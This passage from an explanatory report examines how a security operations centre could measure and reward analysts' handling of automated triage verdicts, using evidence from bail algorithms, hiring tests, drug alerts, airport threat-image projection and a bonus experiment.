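If the SOC rechecks only overrides, it will find that nine of analyst A's ten were right but won't discover the 21 attacks A missed. As long as the only wrong verdicts it knows about are those that somebody overrode, every analyst who has caught at least one will appear to have an error-catch rate of 100%. This overestimate shrinks slowly as more mistakes are discovered. If one in ten of the errors A accepted were later found, A would still appear to have caught nine of about 11 wrong verdicts, or roughly 81%, when the true figure is 30%.

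A random sample of accepted verdicts avoids this, but it has to be large. Among 100 of A's 990 acceptances, a reviewer would find about two missed attacks on average, and one sample in ten would contain none. The reviewer also shouldn't see the tool's verdict or the first analyst's decision, since either could sway their judgement. Even careful reviewers won't always agree, as the borderline tickets at the university SOC showed.

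For some alerts, later incidents provide firmer evidence of whether the analyst was right. If an investigator traces stolen data back to a login that an analyst dismissed, no second opinion is needed to show that the dismissal was wrong. But such evidence may emerge months later or never, so an analyst can have a clean record through luck.

The SOC can avoid the wait by seeding the queue with test alerts whose correct answers it already knows, which also lets every analyst face the same cases. Some of these alerts must carry a wrong verdict to test reliance, and making it convincing takes some care. Peh and colleagues instructed an AI model to state a falsehood, and it refused in all five attempts. Sometimes it explained why, which would have revealed the test. They now let the model write an honest draft, then use software to insert errors that are common in machine-written summaries, such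 as adding a claim that the source does not support or leaving out something relevant.

Their tests also include true statements that look surprising. Without them, a person could score well by distrusting everything. A SOC could likewise test analysts with a correct "benign" verdict on an odd-looking but legitimate login, and count escalating it as an error.

Live records are also harder to interpret when staff choose whether to use the tool. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, some radiologists used the AI software to read images the AI had marked normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis because the images read with AI were no longer comparable with those read without it. Similarly, if analysts use an assistant mainly for routine tickets,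 they will seem to make fewer mistakes with it even if it doesn't help them.

### How many wrong verdicts does a fair score need?

If an analyst catches three of six seeded errors, the error-catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%. That range is too wide to show whether the analyst catches most errors or misses most of them. To narrow it to about 10 points either side, the SOC would need roughly 100 seeded errors for that one analyst, which would take about five months at one per shift.

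Perfect scores on small tests are also misleading. Peh and colleagues check each of their test questions by having an AI answer it alone five times. They note that an AI that fails all five times might still succeed as often as 45% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an analyst who catches five errors out of five might have a true detection rate as low as 55%. The formula for d′ also fails when a score is 0% or 100%, because z becomes infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the number caught and one to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5/6, or 92%.

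Thirty wrong automated verdicts per analyst are enough to show that A and B catch errors at different rates. The interval is about 15% to 49% for A and about 65% to 94% for B. But A's 90% override accuracy is based on only ten overrides, so the true figure could be as low as 55%.

These intervals account for the chance error in a small sample, but not for the choice of cases. Peh and colleagues cite research showing that a person's score on practical tasks depends heavily on which tasks they get. An analyst's results on six seeded phishing emails would be weak evidence of how they handle stolen passwords. Pooling results partly solves the problem, because ten analysts who each see ten varied cases provide 100 answers about the team and the tool. That is enough to show whether the team misses many wrong verdicts, but not to rank its members.

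### How could analysts game these measures?

Each measure has at least one easy way to raise the score without making better decisions.

| What the SOC rewards | How to score well |
|---|---|
| A low override rate | Accept every verdict |
| A high override rate | Override at random |
| High override accuracy | Override only the most obvious errors |
| A high error-catch rate | Override everything |
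| High relative AI reliance | Give a careless first answer, then switch to the tool's |
| High relative self-reliance | Never change a first answer |
| High sensitivity | Leave difficult tickets to colleagues |
| Good results on seeded test alerts | Learn to recognise the tests |

In the example of 1,000 alerts, an analyst who made one correct override and accepted every other verdict would have perfect override accuracy but miss 29 attacks. One who escalated everything would have a perfect error-catch rate but create 970 needless escalations. Reporting the two measures together reveals both problems, as does a single weighted total of errors. If a missed attack counts ten times as much as a needless escalation, the total is 300 for accepting everything and 970 for escalating everything, compared with 211 for A and 75 for B. However, the SOC can calculate this total only if it knows about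 the missed attacks.

The measures that use a first answer work only if the analyst can't see the verdict beforehand. An analyst who finds the verdict in another browser tab could enter it as their first answer, and both ratios would then exclude the case because the answer and the verdict agree.

Analysts might recognise a seeded alert because it names an employee who doesn't exist, or because a colleague had the same one last week. They could then check the seeded alerts carefully and skim the rest. Peh and colleagues keep their questions secret to avoid this problem, because a question that has circulated no longer measures the same thing.

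They also record how long people take but keep time out of the score, because someone who sends an AI's work unread will always be fastest. They compare speed only among people who have met the passing standard. To check the scoring, they graded 155 attempts that simply copied the AI's output, and one passed.

A SOC could run a similar check by calculating the score of an analyst who accepted every automated verdict. The scoring in Bono's trial fails this check, because an analyst who copied the agent's verdicts would have outscored the average analyst.

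## Have measures and rewards based on overrides been tested?

Holstein and colleagues offered members of the public who were sorting pictures a bonus for answering correctly without accepting an AI's advice. The bonus made them accept the advice much less often but did not clearly make them more accurate. In workplaces, researchers have mostly measured how good people's overrides are without changing pay or feedback. Airports run tests similar to seeded test alerts on a large scale, but those tests don't involve automated verdicts.

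### How large should the bonus be?

In the accept-or-check model, effort leads people to accept advice even when their own work would be more accurate. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, for doing the work and getting the right answer. Accepting is worth the same as before, but checking is now worth:

P_H × (γ + θ) − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

As before, P_H is the person's chance of being right after doing the work, γ and β are the reward and the penalty, and λ is the cost of the effort. Comparing the two options gives a new rule for accepting an AI whose chance of being right is P_AI:

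P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The last term disappears when the expected bonus, θ × P_H, equals the cost of the effort:

θ = λ/P_H

With this bonus, a person accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely to be right as their own. In the earlier example, an analyst who is right 95% of the time accepts any verdict that is at least 87% likely to be right, because checking costs 0.08. A bonus of 0.08/0.95, or about 0.084, raises that threshold to 95%.

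A bonus that is too large also does harm. A bonus of 0.2 would raise the threshold to 1.06, so the analyst would check every verdict, even from a tool that was never wrong.

### The experiment

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 US residents online and assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves on a separate screen. The AI was likely to do better than people on ten of the pictures and worse on another ten, and the two were about equal on the rest.

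| Pay scheme | Right answer after accepting | Right answer after choosing to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI less than 50% confident | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI at least 50% confident | 3p | 3p |

Participants could earn up to £1.80 under every scheme, on top of a flat £1. To keep this maximum equal, the researchers halved the basic reward in the two bonus groups. Compared with standard pay, people on the fixed bonus therefore earned no more for solving a picture correctly and half as much for accepting a right answer.

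| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers in five minutes | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

The last row is the published average accuracy multiplied by the published average number of pictures completed. The group with the targeted bonus had the highest accuracy but the fewest right answers, because its members completed fewer pictures. They also reported a heavier mental workload than the group on standard pay. The difference in pictures completed is clear only between the two bonus groups, and the gap between the targeted group and the group on standard pay could be due to chance.

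In a SOC with a long queue, the slower work could cancel out the benefit of higher accuracy, because more alerts would go unopened.

### Did accuracy really improve?

The paper reports the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, with a t-value of 5.04. A t-value compares a difference with the amount of chance variation expected in it, and values above about 2 usually count as significant. The paper also gives the size of the gain as d = 0.09, or 9% of a standard deviation. For two groups of 60 people, these numbers should be linked by:

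t ≈ d × √(60/2)

That gives about 0.5, a tenth of the published value. The discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers weighted participants. They gave more weight to people with more precise scores, and someone who completed 25 pictures with 64% accuracy would have a weight of about 110. If the calculation treated the weights as numbers of people, each group of 60 would count as more than 6,000, and the t-value would be about 5.

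With 60 people per group, the targeted bonus could plausibly have changed accuracy by anywhere from -3 to +5 points. The one-point fall under the fixed bonus is just as uncertain. A benefit from the targeted bonus ought to appear on the pictures better suited to people, and accuracy on those did rise from 50% to 57%. But the t-value for this gain is only about 1.4 by the same method, so it could also be chance.

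The fall in acceptance is far too large for this problem to explain. The same method gives it t-values of about 9 for the fixed bonus and 7 for the targeted bonus.

The size of the fall is less certain, because the weights also affect the averages. A person who accepted one answer in 25 counted several times as much as one who accepted half, so the 13% and 20% mainly reflect people who hardly ever accepted. Each type of picture made up a third of the set, and averaging the published rates for the three types gives 48% acceptance under standard pay, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one. These averages are only a rough correction, because the published rates were weighted in a similar way.

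### Copying the AI to collect the bonus

Some participants chose to solve a picture themselves but then gave the AI's answer. They had already seen it and could still earn the bonus if it was right. Several admitted this, and one wrote that if the AI's answer supported their own view, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment".

People who chose to solve gave the AI's answer 17% of the time under standard pay, 45% with the fixed bonus and 32% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues treat this rate as a measure of gaming, but it also includes people who did the work and honestly agreed with the AI. The 17% must be mostly honest agreement, since that group had no bonus to collect. Honest agreement would also rise when people solved more of the pictures that the AI had right.

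The results for the pictures that suited the AI better are harder to explain without copying. The researchers had chosen pictures that the AI got right and that earlier viewers, working without it, found difficult, so accuracy should have fallen if people had set the AI's answer aside. The fixed bonus cut acceptance on these pictures from 73% to 30%, yet accuracy rose from 81% to 84%.

Participants' final answers may have changed little when accepted and copied AI answers are counted together. If the copying rates are shares of all pictures, and the averages across the three picture types are the better measure of acceptance, final answers matched the AI's about 65% of the time under every scheme. With the published overall acceptance rates instead, the totals are 68%, 58% and 52%, a real decline but a much smaller one than the fall in acceptance alone. A SOC that counted how often analysts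 clicked "accept" could therefore see a large improvement while their decisions stayed almost the same.

Copying also changes how large a bonus has to be. A copier earns the bonus whenever the AI is right, so checking pays only if:

(γ + β + θ) × (P_H − P_AI) > λ

In the example with a 95% accurate analyst and a 90% accurate AI, the accuracy difference is 0.05 and the stakes, γ + β, are 1. The bonus would have to exceed 0.6, about seven times the 0.084 that is enough when nobody can copy. It has in effect become an ordinary reward for accuracy. If the AI is more accurate than the analyst, no bonus of this kind is large enough.

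The experiment also shows that an employer can easily misjudge how long checking takes. Holstein and colleagues set the fixed bonus at 3p because they assumed that solving a picture takes 20 seconds. The fixed-bonus group solved most of its pictures and still completed about 27 in five minutes, an average of less than 15 seconds per picture. Copying may have lowered that average. At that speed, a bonus of less than 2p would have balanced the two choices.

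A targeted bonus has a further weakness for security work because it directs people to cases where the AI's confidence score is low, which gives them no reason to check a wrong verdict with a high score. The researchers had adjusted their AI's confidence scores to match its accuracy. A SOC would have to do the same with its triage tool and repeat the adjustment as attacks changed.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

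Researchers have learned more about override quality from courts than from security teams. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

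Those decisions are hard to judge because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar groups of defendants. The most lenient judges release many people whom others would detain, and what happens to those people shows how risky the detained group probably was. The researchers used this to compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% it rated least risky.

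On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10%, or about six judges, did better. The researchers allowed for chance variation when they estimated the size of this group.

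The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A manager who watched only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

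The less accurate judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results. Analysts might similarly escalate anything that resembles a recent breach in the weeks after it.

A SOC that assigns alerts at random could use the same method. It could estimate how many attacks are among the alerts that analysts close by comparing those analysts with the colleagues who escalate the most alerts, provided tier 2 investigates the escalated alerts well enough to recognise an attack. The estimate would need many attacks, though, which makes it harder than in bail, where about one in six released defendants misses court or is arrested again.

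### Hiring managers and prescribers

A study of hiring also found that overrides tended to make results worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and introduced a job test. After the firms' 131 locations began using the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires.

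The comparison is between managers, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake, and length of stay is only part of what makes a good employee. But like the bail results, the comparison is a reason not to assume that people override a tool because they know something it doesn't.

Hospitals provide the most data on overrides. Their software warns prescribers about allergies, harmful drug combinations and unsuitable doses. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of the 4.4 million alerts the software produced. Overriding a drug warning is like closing an alert that a triage tool has labelled malicious, so these studies are about under-reliance and alert fatigue, and provide little evidence about wrong "benign" verdicts.

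Whether the overrides were right depended heavily on the alerts:

| | Kidney-related alerts | Alerts for 20 medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that reviewers examined | 289 overrides | 382 alerts, 200 of them overridden |
| What they found | 29.4% of overrides appropriate | 7.3% of alerts clinically relevant |

The kidney figures come from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, in which prescribers overrode 78% of the alerts. The other column comes from *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*. Its researchers deliberately chose medicines whose alerts were often overridden because they expected many of those alerts to be unhelpful. Dismissing all 382 alerts unread would have been correct about 93% of the time.

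Override accuracy therefore depends partly on how good the tool is. An analyst with a poor tool can score 93% without any skill, while a careful analyst with a good tool may struggle to reach 50%. A fair comparison needs analysts who handle the same kinds of alert, or a benchmark such as the random overrides in the bail study.

Reviewers' judgments of whether an override was appropriate seem to reflect real danger. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study by Wong and colleagues that counted actual and potential drug injuries. There were 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Some of the gap may exist because the patients in the inappropriate group were sicker to begin with.

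More than four-fifths of the inappropriate overrides still caused no recorded injury, so a hospital that judged prescribers only by patient outcomes would have missed them. Similarly, a SOC that questions closed alerts only after a breach will miss wrongly closed alerts that didn't lead to one.

### What happened when feedback or scrutiny changed

None of the studies of hiring, drug alerts or judges' overrides changed how people were paid or what feedback they got on their decisions. Two other studies looked at similar changes, one to feedback and one to public scrutiny.

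In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how closely managers who set clearance prices at the fashion chain Zara followed the price cuts that its software recommended. At first, the managers followed few of the recommendations. Zara then showed them a measure of revenue, which made no significant difference. When it added a reference point for judging that measure, managers followed the recommendations more often and were less likely to cut a price that the software would have kept.

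A score may therefore have little effect until people know what counts as a good one. An analyst who learns that they caught 60% of the tool's errors might not know whether that is good until they also learn that the team average is 80%. However, Zara's managers responded by following the software more often, which is an improvement only if the software was right more often than they were. Feedback that made analysts agree more with a triage tool could lead them to catch fewer of its wrong verdicts.

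Public scrutiny increased judges' agreement with algorithmic recommendations without improving results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared bail decisions before and after competitive elections. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their rate of agreement returned to normal soon afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

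We would expect this if people feared blame. If a SOC published a list of missed attacks with analysts' names, analysts might likewise escalate more of the alerts that the tool labelled malicious, without getting better at recognising attacks.

### Test images in airport baggage screening

Airport security officers look for weapons and bombs that almost never appear, much as analysts look for rare intrusions. Many airports therefore insert pre-recorded X-ray images of threats into images of passengers' real bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was a test. The officer then has to inspect the bag again without the inserted image.

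The tests measure how many threats each officer finds. They also show officers threats more often, because people are worse at spotting things they seldom see. Airports in the European Union must give extra training to officers who score below a minimum. At many of these airports, those officers can't return to screening until they pass another test, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

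Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million test images that 728 officers saw at one European airport over four years. The images appeared on 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many test images an officer must see before the officer's score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers instead of luck. A reliability of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation comes from luck.

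Reliability rises with the number of tests according to a standard formula, in which r is the reliability of the original set and k is how many times longer the new set is:

New reliability = k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

If 125 images give a reliability of 0.7, doubling the number of images raises it to 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. The table shows how many images the airport needed, and how long a SOC would take to reach the same numbers with one seeded alert per shift.

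| Reliability | Suitable use | Images per officer, average | Images per officer, final six months | Time at one per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 | 189 | 6 months |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about a person | 214 | 324 | 11 months |
| 0.9 | Ideal for decisions about a person | 481 | 728 | 2 years |

In the final six months, 82% of officers saw too few images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough for 0.9. More images were needed by then because average scores had risen to around 90%, leaving little room for officers' scores to differ. Officers may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell from the study whether the tests themselves improved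 anyone's detection.

A SOC might need fewer tests because it could make them harder. Only about half of the analysts in Microsoft's trial caught the planted wrong "benign" verdict, so scores on tests that hard could vary widely between analysts. A SOC could also test more often. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, an analyst with 200 alerts per shift would see about six tests per shift and reach 214 tests in under two months. But six careful checks of ten minutes each would take an hour of every shift.

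The US Transportation Security Administration judges scores over a shorter period. Its managers had to review scores every month and send any officer below a target for more training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). If American officers saw as many images as those at Buser and colleagues' airport, about 58 a month, the reliability of a monthly score would be only about 0.5. About half the variation in scores would be luck, so some officers would be retrained because of an unlucky month.

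GAO found that airports also failed to send complete results to the national database in every year it examined, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. This limited the agency's ability to use the scores to improve training. A SOC that spreads its seeded alerts across several tools could end up with similar gaps in its records.

### Do the airport tests predict real performance?

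Buser and colleagues compared officers' scores on the test images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers with higher scores also caught more of these items. In their model, an officer one standard deviation above average would catch about 85% of them, compared with 79% for an average officer. The difference is modest but useful, and most workplace scores have weaker evidence behind them.

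The officers also found a larger share of the test images than of the real items, so their scores overstated how well they found real items. Some of the images were probably too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 test images, and the officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They reported such problems in 65% of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but in 8% of those that showed it in a bag.

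Seeded alerts could fail in similar ways. An alert about a stolen password looks odd if the account has no other activity that day, just as a gun looks odd on top of a purse. Basing the alert on a real employee's records would help, as placing the threat in a real bag does, but the SOC would then have to withdraw the alert before anyone locked that employee's account.

Two differences limit how far the airport results apply to automation bias. The machines at the airport Buser and colleagues studied did not detect explosives automatically, so officers had no verdict to accept or reject. The scores also measure how well officers search, whereas a seeded alert with a wrong verdict would test whether an analyst still searches after a tool has labeled the activity harmless.

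The airport system also records only hits and misses, so an officer could get a perfect score by stopping every bag, although the long queue would soon make this obvious. Buser and colleagues suggest using complete images of bags, including some without threats, so that airports can measure false alarms as well.

Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores. This is the closest existing practice to paying analysts for their results on seeded alerts. But they studied a single airport and did not compare officers with and without such rewards, so their results don't show whether the rewards help.

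### Paying for right answers in a SOC

None of these experiments or field studies took place in a SOC, and the SOC studies described earlier did not compare different rewards.

Holstein and colleagues expect their bonus to be harder to use where employees have fixed salaries or where the right answer emerges only after a long delay, and both are true of most SOCs. Seeded alerts would remove the delay, but the SOC could then pay the bonus only on those alerts. If s is the share of alerts with a known answer, the bonus has to grow to make up for the rest:

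θ = λ/(s × P_H)

Suppose an analyst values the effort of a check at 50 cents and is right 95% of the time. If correct answers on every alert earned a bonus, it would need to be about 53 cents to make up for that effort. If only tests earned the bonus, and 2.9% of alerts were tests, it would need to be about $18 per test. The expected cost to the employer is the same either way, about $20 for every 40 alerts checked, but the larger bonus would give analysts more reason to learn to recognise the tests.

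The SOC would also have to prevent copying, which was easy in Holstein and colleagues' experiment because participants saw the AI's answer before they chose. It could show only the tool's confidence at first, and reveal the verdict after the analyst has either accepted it unseen or recorded an independent answer. A trial could compare this arrangement with ordinary pay using the same seeded alerts, and measure how many wrong verdicts each group catches, how many right ones it rejects and how many alerts it leaves unopened.
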